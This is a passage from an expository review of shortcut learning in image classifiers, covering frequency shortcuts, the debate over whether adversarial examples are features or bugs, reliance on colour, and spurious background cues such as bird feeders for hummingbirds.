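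2. For each set, filter a sample of training images so that only those frequencies remain, run them through the network, and calculate the average loss for every class. A low loss means that the network still gives the correct class a high probability.
3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the surviving sets into smaller patches, draw 60% of those at random, and test again.
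5. Continue through six stages, down to patches of 2×2. For each class, the set with the lowest loss at the end is its dominant frequency map.

The search has six stages, each keeping 60% of what the previous one left, so the final map contains about 5% of the spectrum. One pass through the images covers all the classes, which removes most of the running time. The search took 220 hours for a ResNet-18 on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that the older method would have needed 8,500 hours, or almost a year, based on its running time for ten classes.

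The new search also found stronger shortcuts. The ten-class ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners using only the frequencies in the new map, compared with 8% using the older map. For oxen, the figures were 90% and 2%. Because the search uses random draws, repeated searches gave different frequencies for the same class, but the filtered images still looked alike. A shortcut therefore seems to be a visual pattern that several sets of frequencies can produce, rather than one fixed set.

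To decide whether a class has a shortcut, Wang and colleagues filter its test images with its own map and measure the share that the network still recognises. The class counts as a shortcut class if the share exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means a stronger shortcut. They applied this test to two ResNets, a standard vision transformer (ViT-B) and a compact transformer (CCT). The numbers of shortcut classes, out of 1,000, were:

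| Network | Over 10% recognised | Over 50% | Over 70% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Weak shortcuts were common, but only 33 classes had a shortcut strong enough for ResNet-50 to recognise most of their images from 5% of the spectrum. The search may have missed some strong shortcuts, because Wang and colleagues limited the number of draws to reduce computation. Both transformers had at least as many shortcut classes as the ResNets at all of these thresholds, so convolution isn't the cause.

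On the filtered images, ResNet-18 exceeded 90% accuracy for only one class, "window screen". It recognised 94% of the filtered window screens and 66% of the ordinary photographs, so the 95% of the spectrum that the filter removed had made its answers worse. ResNet-50 and ViT-B behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues infer that the networks rely mainly on the mesh and have learned little else about window screens.

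Another possible explanation is that the filtering itself creates a mesh-like pattern. An image rebuilt from a small set of waves tends to contain regular, repeating stripes, whatever the photograph showed. The test for shortcut classes counts only correct detections, not false alarms, so it can't distinguish a network that has found the screen from one that would label many such images "window screen". Applying the same filter to other classes, as in the 2023 experiments, would help settle this.

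### When a frequency shortcut helps

Wang and colleagues report that most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures, so they expected the shortcuts to work wherever texture is preserved. They used the same networks to compare shortcut classes with the remaining classes on several altered versions of ImageNet.

| Test images | Is the usual texture present? | Shortcut classes compared with other classes |
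|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Yes | Better |
| Photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects | Largely | Better |
| Black-and-white sketches | Mostly not | About the same |
| Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions | Often not | Worse |

The pattern was much the same for ResNet-50 and both transformers. A shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, fails when conditions change, but these rules fail only under some changes. A benchmark of blurred and noisy photographs could make a network that relies on texture look more reliable than it is.

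Shortcut classes did better on ordinary photographs as well as corrupted ones, so they may simply be easier classes, and their results on corrupted photographs don't show that shortcuts cause robustness. Their lead disappeared on sketches and reversed on renditions, which is stronger evidence because the classes were the same and the main change was in how the objects were depicted. Wang and colleagues still go too far in calling frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias, because they compared classes within trained networks and didn't train any network without the shortcuts to see whether its preference for texture would fall.

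They also suggest that shortcuts do no harm if the network learns other features as well. Their example is CCT, which had the most shortcut classes but was more robust than ResNet-50. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs (80.6% for CCT and 80.1% for ResNet-50), but on corrupted images CCT reached 57.7% and ResNet-50 48.9%. For its strongest shortcut classes, CCT did better on whole photographs than on filtered ones, so it was evidently using more than the shortcut. But the two networks differ in architecture and training, and either difference could explain the gap in robustness.

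## Predictive patterns too faint for people to see

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. A person still sees a dog, but the network may be highly confident that it is a frog. Many researchers treated such mistakes as defects, caused for instance by overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class, and that networks learn them because they improve accuracy. An attacker can then reverse these patterns with a tiny change to the image. Other researchers have reproduced the main experiment but still disagree about what it shows.

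### Making an adversarial example

The usual method is projected gradient descent, which requires access to the network's weights. To make a network label a dog as a frog:

1. Calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's loss for the label "frog".
2. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds a limit ε, scale it back to the limit.
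4. Repeat, for instance 100 times.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the total change to an image as the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 distance). They limited it to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour image, would alter each number by 0.9% of the brightness range.

### Useful and robustly useful features

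In this work, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

which means that f(x) tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed change δ to each image:

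average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a useful non-robust feature. Suppose one feature responds to pointed ears and has an average y · f(x) of 0.8, and the worst allowed change lowers this by 0.1. It is robustly useful, with 0.7 left. A faint pixel pattern might have an average of 0.3 and lose 0.9, which leaves −0.6. It helps on ordinary images, but under attack it points to the wrong class. (The numbers are invented.)

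The loss is easy to calculate for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that

average under attack = average of y · f(x) − ε|a| / s

where a is the list of pixel weights, |a| is its length, and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the images, before scaling. If photographs differ little in some pattern, s is small, and a tiny change can outweigh the natural differences. High-frequency patterns are typically of this kind.

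Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, which discourages the network from using features that an attacker could reverse.

### Training on images stripped to robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. They couldn't edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered its pixels until the network's last layer before the class scores gave nearly the same numbers for both. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image should contain the features that the ResNet-50 uses, while any other features come from the random image and have no connection with the label.

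They trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on the original test images, with and without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained ResNet-50 as the filter.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
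| Ordinary training, images from the robust filter | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images from the standard filter | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The robust filter raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, even though the new network was not trained on attacked images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

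The filter is far from perfect, however. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger set of attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and found that models trained on robust-filter images were only about 12% accurate against them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255 and got 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. It also found signs that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

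### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave networks only non-robust features to learn from. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to a new class, and used that class as its label. In one version, they picked the new class at random. In the other, they always picked the next class on the list, so every dog image was labeled "frog". To a person, the pictures look ordinary but have the wrong labels. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

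| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

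This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, in which the robust-filter images visibly showed the class on the label. Here the visible content doesn't help, so the network's accuracy has to come from the tiny changes. The version with shifted labels is the more convincing of the two, because a network that learned visible features from it would label dogs as frogs and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network instead gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% and the shifted label to 65.5%. Those changes apparently contained little for the new network to learn, so it learned the visible features.

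A network trained on the random-label images can still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Pushing each image towards its random label creates a slight correlation between the feature and the label. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label images, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted-label ones. Shifting the labels prevents the network from learning this way because a dog moved from −1 to −0.9 still looks like a dog by this feature, but now has another class's label.

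People may perceive some of what the networks pick up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance for most of the images. But choosing between suggested labels is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted.

### Why one image can fool several networks

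An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, sometimes into giving the same wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares this to finding the same bug in several hastily written programs. If photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the class, different networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and an attack that reverses those patterns will fool all of those networks. The shared errors are hard to explain if each example exploits an accidental defect in one network's weights.

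Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the shifted-label images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored highest on ordinary test images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is what their explanation predicts, although five architectures are a small sample.

### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

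In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He trained eleven ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and altered each image so that the first network would give the wrong class while the other ten would stay correct. He repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images and, for comparison, with adversarial examples made by the usual method.

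| Method | Fools a newly trained ResNet-18 | New network gives correct labels | New network gives shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the original network 99.3% of the time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct classes. He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He made images that were all black or all white, added some pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand pixel changes of 0.9, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed at 0.01. The ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels.

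Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They did say so in a footnote to the original paper, though its title suggests otherwise. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of transfer, since other networks learn nothing from the examples that don't fool them.

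They also argued that networks trained on the shifted-label images learn the fragile features in preference to the visible ones, but this depends on the kind of attack. When Nakkiran used the usual method but changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it had relied more on visible features than on fragile ones.

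### Copying features from the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that such a result doesn't require the altered pixels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, ran it on the training images, and kept the 18,768 it misclassified, along with its wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argued that the labels carry information about the first network, so the second partly copies it, a process called distillation. He also trained a network on pictures of clothing labelled by a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it classified 91% of real digits correctly.

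Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the second network copies features from the first, but argued that copying them would help only if they also worked on ordinary images. If the first network had learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it might label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network could learn the association from that label. Distillation alone also can't explain why networks learn nothing from Nakkiran's examples, whose labels match the first network's answers as well.

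This reply is convincing, but Wallace's result shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that a network uses invisible patterns, because the green background is visible. The case for faint patterns also depends on how small the pixel changes were.

Goh showed that, under the definition, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though it contains no fragile pattern that predicts anything. Engstrom and colleagues agreed but pointed out that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would associate the useful part with the wrong class.

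### Networks trained without labels

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful only for networks trained to predict labels. They trained networks on images made with the robust and standard filters described above, using three objectives that don't involve labels. In contrastive training, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. In masked image modelling it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion training it learns to remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same objective achieves with ordinary images.

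For CIFAR-10, contrastive training scored 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. The lowest scores across all the objectives, including ordinary training with labels, were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training objective, not "real" features.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the non-robust features. The standard-filter images visibly show one object but carry the label of another. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn the faint pattern instead of the visible object, so poor results are to be expected. Li and colleagues' transfer test avoids this problem. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception network that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives,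 even when both were ResNet-50s.

These results count against the idea that any network trained on the same photographs will depend on the same fragile patterns. They don't refute the weaker claim that fragile patterns help networks predict labels, which is all the mislabelled images were meant to show.

### Where the question stands in 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, and their small effects add up.

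In a small artificial network that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in such networks. They also say superposition can explain the mislabelled-image experiment, because the altered pixels activate combinations of useful features. But they describe the overlapping features as unrelated to the target class, so it isn't clear why learning to associate them with that class would help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

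Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples alter useful features and how many are bugs. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacked images to four copies trained from different random starts. If the copies' average output changed about as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes, they concluded that the attack had altered useful features. If it hardly changed, they called the example a bug. Many of the weakest attacks produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered useful features.

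Adversarial training protected networks well against the bugs. Attacks on useful features still worked, but they needed changes of about 32/255, or an eighth of the brightness range, which people could probably see. This measure counts any effect shared by the copies as a useful feature, but the five networks could also share defects because they had the same architecture and training recipe.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features cause the standard networks' errors there. Such images are weak evidence for this by themselves, because any two networks will disagree on some images.

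## Colour, backgrounds and objects that accompany the target

People use colour and background to recognise things, but some networks depend on them surprisingly heavily. A ResNet trained to tell bird species apart lost more than half its accuracy on greyscale photographs. Several ImageNet networks label a picture "hummingbird" when it shows only a bird feeder.

### Greyscale, swapped and inverted colours

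The simplest way to measure reliance on colour is to remove it. The usual conversion gives each pixel the brightness

grey = 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

and copies this value into all three of the network's colour channels. With 16 everyday categories, this does little harm. Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy, and *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports an average drop of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people.

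Accuracy can fall much more when a network has to choose among narrower classes. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), converting images to greyscale raised the top-1 error of VGG-M, an older convolutional network, from 27.5% to 51.1% on a subset of ImageNet. Some of the difference may come from the networks, but the scoring matters too, because confusing two breeds of dog does not count as an error when there are only 16 categories.

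An average can also hide large losses in a few classes. Suppose greyscale costs 950 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes one point of accuracy each, and the other 50 classes 60 points each. The average loss is just under four points, which looks harmless, but the network has become nearly useless for those 50 classes. (The numbers are invented.)

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, showed how much the drop in accuracy from changing colours depends on what the network has to tell apart. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on six smaller collections of normally coloured photographs, then tested it on normal, greyscale and recoloured ones. The recolouring moved the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green channel and the red values into the blue channel, so strawberries turned blue and green leaves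 turned red.

| Collection | Normal colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten broad classes | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, 37 breeds | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| Oxford Flowers, 102 kinds | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 61.4% | 34.1% | 31.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 47.5% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| CUB-200, 200 species of bird | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |

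Relative accuracy on greyscale ranged from 0.91 for the ten broad classes to 0.40 for the birds. ResNet-18s trained from scratch depended even more on colour, and their accuracy on the flowers fell from 92.0% to 16.9%. Singh and colleagues also trained a MobileNet, a DenseNet and a BagNet from scratch and found a similar pattern across collections. They concluded that the task matters more than the architecture.

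The number of classes may explain some of the differences between collections, but not all of them. CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers have almost the same number of classes, yet networks trained from scratch kept 51% of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 and only 18% on Oxford Flowers.

Swapping a photograph's colour channels only rearranges its information, whereas converting it to greyscale removes some. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues added random channel swaps to the training, then trained the network again on normal colours. It recognised 69.9% of the birds with swapped colours, almost as many as with normal colours (71.5%), but only 45.4% in greyscale. The swapped photographs therefore still contained enough information to identify the birds, and the original network recognised only 17.6% of birds in such photographs because of what it had learned. Missing information probably explains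 part of the drop in greyscale, because some birds differ mainly in colour.

*Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which networks relied heavily on colour to recognise landscapes and wild animals such as deer, foxes and beavers. Similarly, in a psychological experiment described by Singh and colleagues, colour helped people to recognise natural objects such as fruit but had little effect for man-made ones such as aeroplanes. People recognised objects fastest in the right colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in the wrong colours. The networks' accuracy follows the same order, but the differences are much larger.

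Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on photographic negatives, made by replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small network modelled on VGG-16 fell from 79.7% on ordinary images to 38.7% on negatives. When the training images included negatives of nine of the ten classes, the network recognised 75.8% of the negatives from the tenth. In another test, they gave every negative the label of the next class, so that a negative of a car counted as a bird. The network learned to classify both ordinary images and negatives with about 75% accuracy, although the two contain the same outlines.

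Those results show that a convolutional network can learn either to ignore colour or to depend on it. They are weaker evidence of how much published ImageNet networks rely on colour, because the network tested was small and a negative also reverses light and dark. People can recognise at least some negatives well. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), ten people lost only about 1% accuracy on negatives of colour traffic signs, though traffic signs have simple, standard shapes.

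De and Pedersen tested networks with published ImageNet weights. They took the 50,000 validation photographs, removed those without colour, and altered the remaining 49,101. In one set of tests they deleted one or two of the three colour channels, which leaves a strong tint but also darkens the picture. By the greyscale formula above, a white wall keeps 11% of its brightness when only the blue channel is left. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the darkness as much as from the tint.

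Training seems to matter more than depth for robustness to colour changes. *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that deeper ResNets were not significantly more robust to colour variation than shallower ones, but that ResNet-RS-50, a 50-layer ResNet with an improved training procedure, was much more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Recognising objects from colour alone

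The experiments so far removed or changed colour. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, asked instead whether colour is sufficient. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and made three reduced versions of each:

1. For shape, they used another network to estimate the distance to each point on the object, which gives a relief map without colour or texture.
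2. For texture, they converted the object to greyscale and joined four random patches from inside it.
3. For colour, they scrambled the positions of the image's Fourier waves, which leaves a coloured blur without an outline.

They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, for three small groups of classes. They picked the classes by intuition, so that one group seemed distinctive in shape, one in texture and one in colour. They also asked 109 people to name the reduced images, and gave them two ordinary photographs of each class for reference.

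| Classes and observer | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 shape classes, networks | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| 12 shape classes, people | 90.0% | 49.0% | 16.8% |
| 14 texture classes, networks | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| 14 texture classes, people | 33.1% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| 17 colour classes, networks | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| 17 colour classes, people | 32.3% | 19.7% | 46.5% |

Ge and colleagues stress that networks and people are similar, because both did best with the expected cue in every group. But the two differed widely on the shape classes, which include vehicles, where the colour network was right 71% of the time and people 16.8%.

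Some of that gap comes from practice, since each network had trained on hundreds of scrambled images per class and the people had trained on none. The colour images also contain more than colour, because scrambling the waves' positions leaves their strengths intact, and a network can still tell a finely patterned object from a smooth one. Ge and colleagues found that plain colour histograms, which record only how much of each colour is present, worked less well. The 71% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what colour alone provides. It also comes from networks trained on the scrambled images, so it does not directly measure how much a published ResNet relies on colour.

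### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Ge and colleagues cut the background away before they began, but the best-known experiment on backgrounds, *Noise or Signal* (2021), kept them. In it, Kai Xiao, Logan Engstrom and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and wheeled vehicles, and separated the objects from their surroundings. They worked mainly with ResNet-50.

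Xiao and colleagues tested networks on images that contained only the background, and the networks still classified them much better than chance. They also tested images in which an object had been pasted onto a different background. Pasting leaves visible seams, which could lower accuracy whatever the background shows. To control for this, they compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from the object's own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both sets have seams, so the difference in accuracy reflects the information in the background.

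Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. With these backgrounds, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of objects they could otherwise recognise. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts as misclassified if any one of many backgrounds causes an error, so it does not estimate how often networks would misclassify a dog in an unusual place. They also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

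### Tracing a cue to units inside the network

Swapping whole backgrounds shows that something in the surroundings matters, but does not identify it. To find the particular cue, other researchers have started from the network's last layer, which in a ResNet-50 combines the responses of 2,048 units into class scores. If a unit responds to water and adds a lot to the score for "snorkel", the network is probably using water as part of its evidence for snorkels.

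Going through 2,048 units for every class would take too long. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of a ResNet-50 fixed and retrained only the last layer, with a penalty on its weights β:

penalty = λ × [(1 − a) × ½ Σβ² + a × Σ|β|]

The second sum pushes most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly. Only 20 to 30 units per class remained, and accuracy was about two points lower (72.2% against 74.0%). Wong and colleagues then showed people images from two classes that strongly activated the same unit, and asked what the images had in common and whether that shared feature belonged to the object or its surroundings.

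Wong and colleagues used these answers to find edits that would fool the network. When they added a chain-link fence to photographs of other things, the prediction changed to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". These edits consistently changed the predictions of the network with the retrained layer, but worked only in some cases on the original ResNet-50. The original relies less on a few units, so a cue that dominates the retrained network may be one of many in the original. The original's ten most heavily weighted units per class gave 58.5% accuracy alone, compared with 69.8% for the ten in the retrained layer.

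Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, left the last layer alone and ranked the units instead. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because its units tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The procedure was:

1. For each class, multiply each unit's average response, over training images that the network assigns to the class, by the unit's weight in the class score. Keep the five units with the highest products.
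2. For each unit, collect the five images that activate it most. Add heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to make it respond more strongly. If the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires of its cage, the altered image shows which of them matters, because it contains more wires.
3. Show this material to five paid workers, along with a description of the class. If most of them say that the unit responds to the main object, label it core. If most say background or a separate object, label it spurious.
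4. For each unit, find the 65 training images of the class that activate it most, and use the heatmaps as masks for the cue.

Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and these were spread over 93 classes. To check that the masks still marked the right thing across the 65 images, they asked workers to compare the five strongest images with the five weakest. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the heatmaps showed the same thing.

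Singla and Feizi could then test any network by adding noise to one region at a time:

altered pixel = original pixel + σ × z × m

Here z is random noise, σ is its strength, and m is the mask, which is close to 1 on the cue and close to 0 elsewhere. They used noise instead of blacking out the region because a black patch is unlike anything in the training images.

Singla and Feizi's clearest example is the drake, or male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the selected photographs. Mild noise (σ = 0.25) on surroundings such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on parts of the bird such as its head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. They repeated the test with similar total amounts of noise, because the noised regions differ in size, and found similar trends.

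In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious cue lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. This criterion is fairly loose, because a network can rely mainly on the object and still meet it, as long as one part of the object is unimportant.

Singla and Feizi also compared a ResNet-50, a Wide ResNet-50-2, an EfficientNet-B4 and an EfficientNet-B7. In all four, noise of any given strength lowered accuracy about as much on spurious regions as on core regions. They concluded that none of the networks distinguishes between an object and what accompanies it.

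The result is good evidence that surroundings affect the predictions of both families, but the conclusion is too strong. As in the frequency experiments, some of the loss may come from the noise itself causing errors rather than from hiding a cue. The masks for spurious and core cues also come from partly different photographs. Those for spurious cues come from the training photographs in which the cues are most prominent, so the water may matter less in a typical picture of a duck.

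### Photographs that contain only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for spurious cues that are enough to make a network predict a class when the object is absent. They call these cues harmful. Such an error is more serious than losing accuracy when water is noisy, which a network might do without ever reporting a duck on an empty pond.

They also started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but looked for combinations of units instead of single ones. One unit can serve several classes, and the most important units for a class often respond to much the same pictures. For a class with weights w and an image with unit responses φ, they listed the contribution of every unit to the class score:

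ψ(x) = (w₁φ₁(x), w₂φ₂(x), …)

They then applied principal component analysis to the training images of the class. This standard method finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. With v_l for direction l, the score splits exactly into

score = constant + Σ_l α_l(x), where α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × v_l · (ψ(x) − average ψ)

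Each α_l is the amount that one direction adds to the score for this image. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, they tend to pick out different groups of photographs. For "hummingbird", one direction picked out photographs with a bird feeder. Feeders were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

To see what a direction responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues altered a plain grey image to increase α_l. For the feeder direction, the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher then marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest α_l consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps didn't fall mainly on the class object. Labelling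 all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the labels, 322 harmful spurious cues in 233 classes remained.

The most convincing evidence came from unedited photographs, where no mask, noise or seam can explain the networks' answers. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million photographs from the Open Images collection by α_l and looked for ones that contained the cue but not the object. They found photographs that four networks all assigned to the absent class: the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101 (a variant of ResNet), an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The networks labelled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves and other plants "koala", and feeders or red flowers "hummingbird".

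In some of the pictures, the cue led the networks to misclassify an object that was there. They classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the ImageNet classes. They classified fountains with a water jet as fireboats, because more of the training images with such jets show fireboats than fountains.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs each for 100 of the cues. They scored a network by the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a genuine test image of that class than on a photograph with only the cue. A network that ignores the cues should score close to 1.

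| Network, trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | Score, average of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.8% | 0.829 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.9% | 0.834 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 81.1% | 0.850 |

A score of 0.851 means that a photograph without the object ranks above one that contains it about 15% of the time. Across a longer list of networks, more accurate ones tended to do better, but ResNet-101 did much worse than the less accurate ResNet-50. Adversarial training evidently doesn't stop a network from relying on feeders and graffiti.

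Small differences in the table mean little, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of the four networks used in the search had misclassified it. This biases the results against those four, including EfficientNet-B5, and may also bias them against closely related networks. The photographs are also the most extreme of nine million, so they show that such errors exist, but not how often a user would meet one.

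The number of cues found also depends on the criteria. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the extended version of Singla and Feizi's search found 630 spurious cues in 357 classes because it counted all spurious cues, not only harmful ones. It still reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in the new collection, including hummingbirds.

### When context is a legitimate cue

Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that people use context too. A blurred brown bird on a pond is more likely to be a duck than a grouse, so ignoring the pond would be a mistake. They also mention that balance beams and ice-hockey pucks are often missing from the cropped ImageNet test image, so the network can get the label right only from the surroundings.

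It isn't always clear what counts as context. In Singla and Feizi's study, workers judged all five units for "space bar" to be spurious. But a space bar is a plain strip of plastic, and a person would also recognise it by the keys around it. Colour raises a similar problem. Ge and colleagues found that colour was a good cue for military vehicles in one collection because all of them were green, but it would be a poor cue wherever armies paint their vehicles for the desert.

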